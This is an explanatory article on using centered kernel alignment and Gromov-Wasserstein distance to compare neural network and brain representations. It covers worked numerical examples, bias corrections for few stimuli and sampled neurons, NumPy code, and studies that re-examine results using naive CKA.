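# Comparing neural networks with brains using centered kernel alignment and Gromov-Wasserstein distance

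## What is compared when a network is compared with a brain

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance measure how alike two systems are in their responses to the same stimuli. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use them to compare an artificial neural network with a brain, two networks, or two brains. Both measures start from how similar each system's responses to different stimuli are to one another. Suppose a network responds to pictures of a cat and a dog with similar patterns of activity, and to a truck with a very different one. If activity in a region of someone's visual cortex is also similar for the cat and the dog and different for the truck, the two systems count as alike, even if their individual units and neurons respond differently.

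In a simple experiment, a researcher shows 300 photographs to a person in a brain scanner and runs the same photographs through a network trained to recognise objects. One layer of the network has 2,000 units, each of which produces one number per photograph. The scanner produces one number per photograph for each of 1,500 voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue whose blood-oxygen signal it measures. These numbers form two response matrices, tables with one row per stimulus and one column per unit or voxel. The network's matrix is 300 by 2,000 and the brain's is 300 by 1,500. Row 17 stands for the same photograph in both, but the columns have no such correspondence, since column 17 is a network unit in one matrix and a voxel in the other. The layout would be the same for 300 sentences and a language model.

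What a brain column holds depends on the recording method. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method in this example, can measure hundreds of thousands of voxels across the whole brain (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017, *Representational models*), though most comparisons use voxels from only one region. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head with a few hundred sensors, about once a millisecond. Electrodes in the brain, used mostly in animals, record the firing of single neurons or small groups of them, and one implant can carry many channels, as in *1024-channel electrophysiological recordings in macaque V1 and V4 during resting state* (Chen, Morales-Gregorio and colleagues, 2022).

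The number of stimuli varies just as much. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* uses fMRI data from four people who saw 810 object images, and 168 electrode recordings from two macaques that saw 3,200 images. *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain* uses MEG data from four people who each saw 22,248 different images once. In fMRI especially, the columns often outnumber the rows, which matters a good deal for the comparison.

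### Two ways round the missing correspondence

Subtracting one response matrix from the other would not show how similar the network and the brain are, even if both matrices had the same number of columns. The simplest reason, given in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021), is that reordering a network's units can change nearly every entry in its matrix without changing the network.

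*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2024) sorts most existing methods into two groups. Some fit a mapping between the columns of the two matrices. Regression, for example, predicts each voxel from a weighted sum of network units, and a brain score is based on how well it predicts responses to held-out stimuli. Other methods, including CKA, turn each response matrix into a stimulus-by-stimulus table and compare the tables. The researcher's two matrices both become 300 by 300, with one row and one column per stimulus, so units no longer have to be matched to voxels.

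The division between methods that compare tables and methods that fit mappings is not sharp. Harvey and colleagues prove that the distance left after the best possible rotation of one response matrix onto the other equals the Bures distance between the two stimulus-by-stimulus tables. They also find that CKA can differ two- or threefold from the similarity score that belongs to the Bures distance, although both scores use the same tables.

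Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte relate the table of dot products between stimulus patterns to a brain region's function through decoding. If the noise is Gaussian and equal across channels, the table determines how well a linear readout can extract any feature of the stimuli. This applies only to a readout with access to the whole population. A neuron that receives input from only a few of the cells depends on which cells carry the information, and the table doesn't include that.

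### Both tables for three stimuli

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Two network units and three voxels respond to a cat, a dog and a truck.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Dog | 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Truck | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The kernel matrix K contains a similarity for every pair of stimuli within one system. The kernel is usually linear, which means that each similarity is the dot product of the two stimuli's rows. In the network, the similarity between cat and dog is 4×4 + 1×3 = 19, and the similarity between cat and itself is 4×4 + 1×1 = 17.

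The dissimilarity matrix (RDM) holds a distance for every pair. The squared distance between the network's cat and dog is (4−4)² + (1−3)² = 4. The same number follows from the kernel matrix with no further look at the responses, because multiplying out the square gives

D(i,j) = K(i,i) + K(j,j) − 2K(i,j),

and 17 + 25 − 2×19 = 4. Here are all the entries, with one line for each pair in place of a square table:

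| Pair | Network dot product | Brain dot product | Network squared distance | Brain squared distance | Network centered | Brain centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, cat | 17 | 133 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Dog, dog | 25 | 153 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Truck, truck | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| Cat, dog | 19 | 125 | 4 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, truck | 6 | 27 | 10 | 90 | −2 | −18 |
| Dog, truck | 10 | 37 | 10 | 90 | −2 | −18 |

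The brain's squared distances are exactly nine times the network's, so the two systems arrange the three stimuli in triangles of the same shape but different sizes. This is hard to see from the response matrices or the raw dot products. The brain's dot product is nearly eight times the network's for the cat with itself, but only about twice the network's for the truck with itself. Dot products depend on where zero lies, and zero in an fMRI measurement is usually the activity of a resting brain, which has little to do with the zero of a network unit.

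Centering removes that dependence by subtracting from each column its mean over the stimuli (3 and 2 for the two network units) before taking dot products. Equivalently, one can subtract the row mean and column mean from each entry of the kernel matrix, then add back the mean of the whole matrix. After centering, every entry in the brain's kernel matrix is nine times the corresponding entry in the network's.

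Centering came into the method from machine learning, where a kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two data points. A learning algorithm works well only with a suitable kernel, and in 2001 Cristianini and colleagues proposed judging a kernel by how well its matrix lines up with a matrix built from the correct labels. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) showed that this measure can fail without centering. In its example, two groups of points sit at two separate spots, so the score should be perfect. When the groups are equal in size, the uncentered score is 0.71 and the centered score is 1. The gain on real data was uneven. Across the kernels tested on the Splice dataset, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with centered alignment and −0.45 with uncentered alignment, but on the German dataset both correlations were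 about 0.94.

### Representational similarity analysis and CKA

Neuroscience already had its own version, representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing brains, models and behaviour through their representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs), because no one knew which model unit corresponded to which voxel or cell. An RDM records how differently a system responds to each pair of stimuli. RSA computes an RDM for each system and correlates the two, with each stimulus matched to itself. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* uses 118 images, so it has a 118-by-118 RDM for every brain region in fMRI, every millisecond in MEG and every layer of a network, and any two of these can be compared, even across recording types.

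CKA is the cosine between the two centered kernel matrices, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. For the cat, dog and truck it is exactly 1. Williams (2025) shows in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that CKA equals RSA with one added step, which is to center the rows and columns of both RDMs before taking the cosine. In the distance formula, K(i,i) is constant along row i and K(j,j) is constant down column j, so centering cancels both and leaves −2 times the centered kernel matrix. The factor −2 appears in both systems, so it doesn't affect the cosine.

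Williams's result does not make published RSA and CKA scores interchangeable. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the common RSA method, which builds each RDM from correlation distances (one minus the correlation between two patterns) and then often compares the RDMs with a rank correlation. Williams's result covers squared Euclidean distances and the cosine, and he leaves rank correlations aside.

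CKA's centering step also differs from ordinary correlation, which subtracts one overall mean. Suppose one system places the cat at 1, the truck at 0 and the dog at −1 on a line, and another places the cat and dog at 1 and the truck at −2. The squared distances for cat–dog, cat–truck and dog–truck are 4, 1, 1 in the first system and 0, 9, 9 in the second. CKA is 0. The cosine between the uncentered RDMs is 1/3, which, as Williams points out, is the lowest value that three points in a plane can produce. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of distances is −1. An "RSA score" can be any of these measures, so readers have to check which one was used.

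### Which differences a measure ignores

A measure is invariant to a change if the change does not alter the score. Its invariances determine what "similar" means, since two systems that differ only by such a change count as the same.

The brain numbers above describe the network's triangle after it has been rotated into the three-dimensional space of the voxels, enlarged threefold and shifted. CKA does not change when the patterns are rotated or reflected, when every response is multiplied by one constant or, because of centering, when the patterns are shifted. Reordering the columns is a special case of rotation and reflection. *Shape Matching using Gromov-Hausdorff distances* gives the converse as a folklore lemma, which states that two sets of points in the same space with equal pairwise distances differ only by a rigid motion. A distance table therefore fixes the shape completely but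 contains no information about its orientation. The missing information matters for a brain, because a rotation can turn a region with a few highly selective neurons into one where every neuron responds a little to everything.

An arbitrary invertible linear transformation can also stretch some directions more than others. For example, multiplying the network's second unit by ten makes the squared distance 400 from cat to dog and 109 from either animal to the truck, so the cat is now nearer to the truck than to the dog. This changes CKA, but a regression that predicts voxels from units, with no penalty on its weights, gives the same predictions as before, because the weight on that unit can be divided by ten.

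*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), the paper that brought CKA to neural networks, argues that a similarity index should not ignore such stretching. It proves that any index invariant to invertible linear transformations gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent columns as there are stimuli. This happens in the three-stimulus case because a linear transformation plus a shift can turn any triangle into any other. With 300 photographs and 2,000 units, such an index would give a trained network and a random one the same score. Brain scores avoid this problem by penalising large weights and testing on held-out stimuli. The paper also reports that networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar directions of largest variation, and argues that a good index should therefore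 keep the information in the relative size of directions. In its experiments, CKA could match up the layers of such networks where earlier indexes failed. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes CKA as widely used for both artificial and biological systems.

The argument about training applies to brains only by analogy, because it is about networks, but the theorem applies directly, because it depends only on the numbers of rows and columns.

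| Change to the network's responses | Regression from network to brain, no weight penalty | CKA | GW distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, reflection or reordering of columns | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying everything by one constant | No effect | No effect | Changes, unless distances are rescaled first |
| Arbitrary invertible linear transformation | No effect | Changes | Changes |
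| Relabelling the stimuli | Changes | Changes | No effect |

In the last row, the GW distance differs from the other measures. Suppose someone swaps the labels "dog" and "truck" in the brain data. CKA falls from 1 to 0.7, because it now pairs the network's response to the dog with the brain's response to the truck. The GW distance is computed without labels. It is the smallest mismatch between the two systems' internal distances over all the ways of matching their stimuli. In this example, after rescaling, it is still zero.

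Mémoli (2011), in *Gromov–Wasserstein Distances and the Metric Approach to Object Matching*, developed this distance for shapes such as proteins and three-dimensional models, where the matching between two objects' points is often unknown. He treats an object as a set of points with distances between them and a weight on each point. The distance between two objects is zero exactly when some matching of their points preserves all the weights and all the distances between points.

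In a brain experiment, the researcher knows the matching, because row 17 is the same photograph in both tables. Ignoring it makes a low GW distance easier to reach, because the search includes other matchings besides the true one. The researcher can then also run a harder test by checking whether the best matching pairs each photograph with itself. This test doesn't work for the cat, dog and truck, because the cat and the dog are equally far from the truck and can be swapped without changing any of the distances.

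## Computing centered kernel alignment when stimuli are few

Computing CKA from two response matrices takes four steps.

1. Build a kernel matrix for each system, usually with the linear kernel.
2. Center both kernel matrices.
3. Multiply the two centered matrices entry by entry and add up the products. Dividing this sum by (P − 1)², where P is the number of stimuli, gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).
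4. Divide the HSIC between the two systems by the square root of the product of each system's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

For the cat, dog and truck, the products in step 3 add up to 360, so HSIC is 360/4 = 90. The network's HSIC with itself is 10 and the brain's is 810, so CKA is 90/√(10 × 810) = 1. Some authors divide by P² in step 3, which doesn't change CKA because the factor cancels in step 4.

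Linear CKA does not change under rotations because of step 1, under shifts because of step 2, or under overall scaling because of step 4. Step 4 also makes CKA a cosine, since it divides the sum of products by the lengths of the two matrices.

With a linear kernel, HSIC also equals the sum of the squared covariances between every network unit and every voxel. Kornblith and colleagues use this equality to relate CKA to regression. The cat, dog and truck example has two units and three voxels, and the dot products of their centered columns are 6, 12, 12, 4, 2 and −4. Their squares again add up to 360. This method takes less computation when there are more stimuli than columns.

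CKA can use kernels other than the linear one. Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two variables are independent, which requires a kernel that can detect any kind of dependence. A linear kernel detects only covariance. In the earlier example with a CKA of 0, the second system's positions on the line are an exact function of the first's (three times the square, minus two), but the covariance is zero. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance as exp(−distance²/2σ²), would give a score above 0 here, but it requires a value for σ, the distance over which similarity fades. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between stimuli and found that both kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. They used the linear kernel by default, and most later work has too.

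### Each stimulus compared with itself

The four steps give naive CKA, which the literature often calls biased CKA. It can be high for two systems that have nothing in common. For example, two systems might each represent four stimuli, with every stimulus having a similarity of 1 with itself. The first system treats stimuli 1 and 2 as slightly similar to each other, and likewise 3 and 4. The second treats 1 and 3 as slightly similar, and likewise 2 and 4. All other similarities are 0.

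| Pairs | First kernel | Second kernel | First, centered | Second, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stimulus with itself | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

No two stimuli are similar to each other in both systems, yet naive CKA is 0.94. The four diagonal entries contribute 4 × 0.49 = 1.96 to the sum of products and the twelve others contribute 0.6, for a total of 2.56. The same sum for each matrix with itself is 2.72, so CKA is 2.56/2.72 = 0.94. Most of the score comes from each stimulus resembling itself, which is true in any system.

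The diagonal also affects the score indirectly. The means subtracted in centering include the 1s on the diagonal, so every off-diagonal entry in the centered matrices is negative and the products of corresponding entries are all positive. The diagonal therefore has to be removed before centering, because removing it afterward would still leave a score of 0.6/0.76 = 0.79.

Chun and colleagues split naive HSIC in the same way, into a sum over pairs of different stimuli and a sum over stimuli paired with themselves. The first sum has P(P − 1) terms and the second, the diagonal, has P, so the diagonal's contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to 1/P and becomes negligible with enough stimuli. The number of stimuli needed depends on the number of columns, and brain experiments often have too few stimuli.

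### The score of random numbers

Suppose both response matrices contain only independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If a matrix has Q columns, the dot product of a stimulus with itself is about Q. The dot product of two different stimuli is zero on average, with a typical size of √Q. The P diagonal entries contribute about P × Q² to the kernel matrix's sum of squares and the rest about P² × Q, so the diagonal's share is about Q/(Q + P).

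When one such matrix meets another, the off-diagonal products are positive as often as negative and cancel out. Only the diagonal products add up. For two systems with Qa and Qb columns, this makes the expected score the geometric mean of the two shares:

naive CKA ≈ √(Qa/(Qa + P) × Qb/(Qb + P)) = 1/√((1 + P/Qa)(1 + P/Qb))

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a nearly identical formula, with P + 1 in place of P. It comes from earlier work on the RV coefficient, an older statistic that is the same as linear CKA. Here are some values:

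| Stimuli | Columns, system A | Columns, system B | Naive CKA of random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.85 |
| 30,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.05 |
| 720 | 25,088 | 839 | 0.72 |
| 720 | 25,088 | 60 | 0.27 |
| 1,854 | 25,088 | 39 | 0.14 |

The first row has the dimensions of the experiment with 300 photographs. A naive CKA of 0.85 in that experiment would not be evidence of any similarity. Avoiding this problem would take roughly 30,000 photographs.

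The two rows with 720 stimuli use region sizes from one participant in Murphy and colleagues' data. In this person, primary visual cortex (V1) has 839 voxels and the left fusiform face area (FFA), which responds strongly to faces, has 60. Even if both regions produced pure noise, V1 would score much higher than the FFA on similarity to the network layer. So naive scores can't rank regions of different sizes by their similarity to one layer, or layers of different widths by their similarity to one region.

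Real responses differ from random numbers in that their columns are correlated. A thousand voxels that mostly rise and fall together behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. Effective dimensionality measures this as (sum of eigenvalues)² divided by the sum of squared eigenvalues, here taken over the eigenvalues of the centered kernel matrix. It is high when many directions carry similar variance and low when a few directions dominate. If one shuffles the stimulus labels of one system in every possible way, the average naive CKA is exactly

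√(γa × γb)/(P − 1),

where γa and γb are the two effective dimensionalities. For independent random columns this reduces to the formula above, apart from a negligible difference. In the four-stimulus example both effective dimensionalities are 2.88, so the average over shuffles is 2.88/3 = 0.96. The observed 0.94 is below what random labels give.

The inflation also affects systems that are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, construct pairs of systems that share part of their signal and have a known true CKA. They prove that for any fixed number of stimuli, naive CKA approaches 1 as the number of columns grows, whatever the true value. By the same counting as before, if both systems had as many columns as there are stimuli, naive CKA would be about 0.63 when the true CKA is 0.25.

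### An estimate of HSIC without the bias

The standard correction predates the use of CKA on neural networks. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007) derived it in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, where they wanted to pick out the measurements that depend most on a dataset's labels, such as whether a patient has cancer. They scored the dependence with HSIC, and their estimate of HSIC is right on average for any sample of at least four data points.

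Their starting point is that HSIC can be written as A − 2B + C, where the three letters stand for averages over stimuli that are drawn independently:

- A is the average of K(i,j) × L(i,j), the two systems' similarities for the same pair of stimuli.
- B is the average of K(i,j) × L(i,q), for two pairs that share one stimulus.
- C is the average of K(i,j) × L(q,r), for two pairs with no stimulus in common.

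A is large when the systems agree on which pairs are similar. It is also large when all similarities are high in both systems, or when the same stimuli are similar to everything in both. B and C remove these two effects, as centering does in the naive version. The naive version is biased because its averages include terms where some of i, j, q and r are the same stimulus. Song and colleagues average only over sets of different stimuli, using pairs for A, triples for B and quadruples for C.

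Nobody has to go through all the quadruples, because the sums simplify. Set the diagonals of both kernel matrices to zero. Write k(i) and l(i) for the sums of row i in the two matrices, and k and l for the sums of all their entries. Then

HSIC = 1/(P(P − 3)) × [ Σ K(i,j)L(i,j) − 2/(P − 2) × Σ k(i)l(i) + k × l/((P − 1)(P − 2)) ].

The first term in the brackets adds up the products for matching pairs. The second uses row sums to correct for stimuli that are similar to many others, and the third uses the totals to correct for the overall level of similarity. A product of row sums also includes some cases in which a stimulus appears twice, so the three terms don't correspond one to one with A, B and C. The factors in front correct for these repeats.

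In the four-stimulus example, the first sum is 0 because no pair is similar in both systems. Every row sum is 0.2, so the second sum is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, and its factor is 1. Each system's row sums total 0.8, so the third term is 0.64/6 = 0.107. HSIC is (0 − 0.16 + 0.107)/4 = −0.0133. When either system is compared with itself, the first sum is 0.16 and HSIC is 0.0267. Centered kernel alignment is the ratio, −0.0133/0.0267 = −0.5.

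Putting these HSIC estimates into the usual CKA formula gives stimulus-corrected CKA, which the literature calls unbiased or debiased CKA. An equivalent way to compute it, due to Székely and Rizzo, is to zero the diagonals, center with slightly different divisors, zero the diagonals again and take the cosine. In Python with NumPy:

```
def corrected_cka(X, Y):          # rows are stimuli
    n = len(X)
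    def center(K):
        np.fill_diagonal(K, 0)
        r = K.sum(axis=1) / (n - 2)
        K = K - r[:, None] - r[None, :] + K.sum() / ((n - 1) * (n - 2))
        np.fill_diagonal(K, 0)
        return K
    K, L = center(X @ X.T), center(Y @ Y.T)
    return (K * L).sum() / np.sqrt((K * K).sum() * (L * L).sum())
```

Replacing the two matrix products with another kernel gives the corrected score for that kernel. With the linear kernel, you don't need to center the columns of X and Y first, because the function already removes any shift.

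Naive CKA lies between 0 and 1, while the corrected version lies between −1 and 1. A negative value doesn't indicate an error. If two systems are unrelated, the corrected score scatters around 0, so it will be slightly negative about half the time. Its average over all possible shuffles of the labels is exactly 0, for any data. For example, the four stimuli can be split into two pairs in three ways, and randomly shuffling the labels makes each split equally likely for the second system. The split that matches the first system scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so the average is 0.

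In the same example, one in three random relabellings gives a perfect score of 1, so an unbiased score can still be very imprecise. Song and colleagues prove that the error in HSIC shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of stimuli, so halving it takes about four times as many stimuli. The formula needs at least four stimuli to work. With three, there are no quadruples to average over, and the modified centering turns every entry into zero. The corrected CKA is therefore undefined for the cat, dog and truck, although their naive CKA is 1.

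The corrected score is still slightly biased because it is a ratio of unbiased estimates, though Chun and colleagues find this effect to be small. They find a much larger bias from recording only some of a region's neurons, which lowers the corrected score.

### Naive and corrected scores on the same brain data

Murphy and colleagues tested how much the correction matters in practice. They first compared a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Naive CKA rose with the number of columns. According to the formula, it should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71. Stimulus-corrected CKA stayed near zero throughout.

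Murphy and colleagues took their brain data from THINGS, a public collection of responses to photographs of objects. From the fMRI part, which has three participants, they used one image from each of 720 object categories. For MEG, they used three of the four participants, one image from each of 1,854 categories, and the 39 sensors over the back of the head, where visual cortex lies. They compared these recordings with two image-recognition networks, ResNet18, which is a standard convolutional network, and CORnet-S, whose designers meant it to resemble the primate visual system. CORnet-S has blocks named after the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT.

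Each comparison was run on the real brain data, on the same data with the image order shuffled, and on a same-sized matrix of random numbers. Only the real data can reflect how the brain responds to particular images.

| Brain data | Naive CKA | Stimulus-corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High in both networks | About zero |
| fMRI from V1, images shuffled | Well above zero, rising through the layers | About zero |
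| fMRI from V1, real order | Slightly higher than shuffled | Small but positive |
| MEG, images shuffled | Above zero, rising through the layers | About zero |
| MEG, real order | Same as shuffled | About zero |

The shuffled data give almost the same curve as the real data, so the naive scores on their own don't show that either network resembles the brain or that the resemblance grows towards the later layers. Since V1 is the same in every comparison, under the formula for shuffled labels the rise can only come from an increase in the effective dimensionality of the network's responses from layer to layer.

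Murphy and colleagues interpret the scores for shuffled data differently. They suggest that naive CKA scores partly reflect a general structure that fMRI data have regardless of the images. But effective dimensionality seems enough to explain the scores, because correlations between voxels make the baseline lower than it is for random numbers, though still well above zero. This fits one of their own checks, in which they generated random data with the mean and standard deviation of each real voxel but without the correlations between voxels. The scores were the same as for ordinary random numbers.

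The choice of MEG time window can mislead in the same way. Murphy and colleagues kept the network layer fixed and placed sensor values from more and more time points side by side, so longer windows had more columns. For random numbers and a layer of 25,088 units, the formula gives a naive CKA of 0.14 with one time point and 0.40 with ten. Naive CKA would therefore rise with window length even if the added time points contained only noise.

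Earlier studies had found that early visual regions resemble the early layers of convolutional networks, and that later regions resemble later layers. Murphy and colleagues looked for this pattern in nine regions, from V1 to areas that respond to faces, places and bodies. It appeared in both networks with stimulus-corrected CKA, but not with naive CKA. An artefact of the correction would be unlikely to produce a pattern that other methods had already found, so this is good evidence that the corrected scores measure something real.

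They then varied the share of images they shuffled, from none to all. The corrected score between V1 and the first layers of ResNet18 fell gradually as that share grew. Shuffling made no difference to the score for the left parahippocampal place area, which had shown no similarity to those layers even before shuffling.

The corrected values were small even where the pattern was clear. Noise in the brain responses is a likelier cause than the limited set of 720 images, the explanation Murphy and colleagues suspect. The correction removes the dependence of the average score on the number of stimuli, so more images would make the score more precise without making it much higher. Noise adds random similarities between different images, which increase the brain's HSIC with itself and therefore the denominator of CKA. These similarities don't average out as the number of images grows, but averaging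 over repeated presentations of each image would reduce them.

The MEG result is weak evidence against a similarity between these networks and MEG responses. It comes from 39 sensors and one way of cleaning the data, and Murphy and colleagues expect that less noisy data would make a similarity easier to detect. The result does show that the naive MEG scores contained no detectable information about the images.

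Naive scores in older papers are still somewhat useful if the papers also report a shuffled control. In the fMRI data, the gap between real and shuffled naive scores was large where the corrected score was large and vanished where the corrected score was zero. Without such a control, a naive score from a few hundred images is nearly impossible to interpret. Murphy and colleagues point out that several papers that used CKA to measure or increase the similarity between networks and brains don't mention using the corrected version.

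### Network comparisons that changed with the correction

The same problem has since turned up in comparisons between networks, where it is easier to see because there is no measurement noise.

Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) use CKA as a training target in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*. They replace the parts of one network step by step with parts of another design, training each new part to respond like the one it replaces. In one experiment they converted the language model GPT-2 Large into the smaller GPT-2 Small by training each small block to match three large ones. The small blocks started with random weights, but their naive CKA with the trained large blocks was already 0.98. This left almost no room for improvement, and training on naive CKA barely helped the final model.

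In plots of the kernel matrices for batches of 256 examples, the few entries comparing an example with itself were far larger than the rest. With stimulus-corrected CKA as the target, the converted model reached a perplexity of 25.0 on a standard text dataset (lower is better), compared with 28.0 for a small model trained without the matching step and 22.1 for GPT-2 Large. In the other conversions, the corrected version did no better than the naive one, or did worse. A biased score can still be used as a training target as long as it can increase, but that use doesn't make its value a good measure of similarity.

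Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared a language model's responses to 1,024 image captions with a vision model's responses to the images. When they added random noise to the language model's responses, naive CKA went up. Noise makes every stimulus more similar to itself but adds nothing consistent to the similarities between different stimuli, so the diagonal takes up a larger share of the kernel matrix. Stimulus-corrected CKA went down when captions and images were correctly paired, as it should, and stayed about the same when the pairs were shuffled. A noisy brain recording can therefore get a higher naive score than a clean one.

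The correction can also affect conclusions about trends. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data become more alike as they get more capable. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, again with 1,024 images and captions. Larger models tend to have wider layers, so their naive CKA would rise even if the similarity did not. Naive CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability, but the correlation fell to 0.45 after Gröger and colleagues calibrated each score against scores from shuffled data.

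The diagonal probably explains only part of the drop. For each pair of models, Gröger and colleagues followed the original study in reporting the highest score among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. Their calibration also removes this advantage, which stimulus-corrected CKA alone would not. In simulations with only one pair of layers, the calibrated scores closely matched stimulus-corrected CKA. Measures based only on whether two models agree on each stimulus's nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85 after calibration, so some of the evidence for convergence remains.

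## Correcting for unrecorded neurons and planning the sample

Stimulus-corrected CKA accounts for the stimuli a researcher didn't show, but not for the neurons they didn't record. An electrode recording misses nearly all of a region's neurons, which lowers the score, sometimes by more than half.

### Each neuron compared with itself

The error comes from the denominator of CKA. With a linear kernel, HSIC adds up squared covariances between columns. The numerator pairs the columns of one system with the columns of the other, so it never pairs a neuron with itself. The denominator compares each system with itself, so it also pairs every neuron with itself. These self-pairs are large because a neuron covaries with itself far more than with most other neurons.

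In a region of ten million neurons, only one in ten million neuron pairs is a neuron paired with itself. In a recording of 200 neurons, the fraction is one in 200, which is enough to make the denominator of CKA too large and CKA too small. Removing the diagonal of the kernel matrix doesn't help, because the diagonal pairs stimuli with themselves, not neurons.

A short calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose every neuron has variance 1 and there are plenty of stimuli. A self-pair then contributes 1, and a pair of different neurons contributes its squared correlation. Over a whole large population the squared correlations average 1/γ, where γ is the population's effective dimensionality. The average over all pairs in a recording of Q neurons is therefore

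1/Q + (1 − 1/Q) × 1/γ = 1/γ × (1 + (γ − 1)/Q).

The true value is 1/γ, so the bracket is the error. CKA divides by the square root of one such factor for each system, which leads to the approximation of Chun and colleagues:

expected stimulus-corrected CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γa − 1)/Qa) × (1 + (γb − 1)/Qb)).

The table shows what the formula gives for two systems with a true CKA of 1. The last column applies when one system is a network, whose factor drops out because a researcher can read out all of its units.

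| Neurons recorded per sampled system | Both sampled, γ = 30 | Both sampled, γ = 300 | One sampled, one complete, γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Chun and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations in which each neuron responds to a random weighted sum of 300 independent stimulus features. With 200 stimuli and 200 neurons per system, their formulas give a stimulus-corrected CKA of 0.40 and a naive CKA of about 0.62. The naive score is closer to the true value only because having few stimuli inflates it, which partly offsets the reduction from having few neurons.

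For a given brain recording, the loss is a fixed proportion of the true score, so networks compared with that recording keep the same order on average. The order of brain regions can change, because regions differ in γ and in the number of recorded neurons. The loss also grows when a few neurons have much higher variance than the rest, since their self-pairs are especially large.

### Leaving out the self-pairs

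The remedy of Chun and colleagues is to average only over pairs of different neurons. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, write it in a form that is easy to compute. Take the stimulus-corrected HSIC of the whole system with itself, subtract the part that comes from each neuron alone, and divide by the number of pairs that remain:

corrected self-HSIC = [HSIC(K, K) − Σ HSIC(Kₙ, Kₙ)] / (Q(Q − 1)).

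K is the kernel matrix built from all Q neurons and Kₙ is the one built from neuron n alone. The numerator of CKA needs no change when the two systems have different neurons, apart from dividing it by Qa × Qb so that it is an average too. The result is stimulus-and-neuron-corrected CKA. In the Python function given earlier for stimulus-corrected CKA, these lines replace the last one:

```
    def self_term(K, X):              # omits each neuron paired with itself
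        q = X.shape[1]
        Z = X - X.mean(axis=0)
        s2, s4 = (Z**2).sum(axis=0), (Z**4).sum(axis=0)
        own = s2**2 * (1 + 1 / ((n - 1) * (n - 2))) - s4 * n / (n - 2)
        return ((K * K).sum() - own.sum()) * q / (q - 1)
    return (K * L).sum() / np.sqrt(self_term(K, X) * self_term(L, Y))
```

If Y contains all of a network's units, `(L * L).sum()` should replace `self_term(L, Y)`. The corrected score can exceed 1 for the same reason that stimulus-corrected CKA can fall below 0. With very few neurons, a self term can be negative, which makes the score undefined.

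The correction doesn't require knowing γ, but planning an experiment does, and γ is hard to read off a small recording. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the usual estimate follows roughly

1/γ(naive) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ,

where P is the number of stimuli. If the true γ is 300, a pilot with 1,000 stimuli and 200 neurons would give about 107. Someone who put 107 into the formula for the loss would expect two identical systems to score 0.65, when they would really score 0.40. The dimensionality paper removes the bias in the same way as before, by averaging only over different stimuli and different neurons. In a simulation with a true γ of 50, this estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of P and Q.

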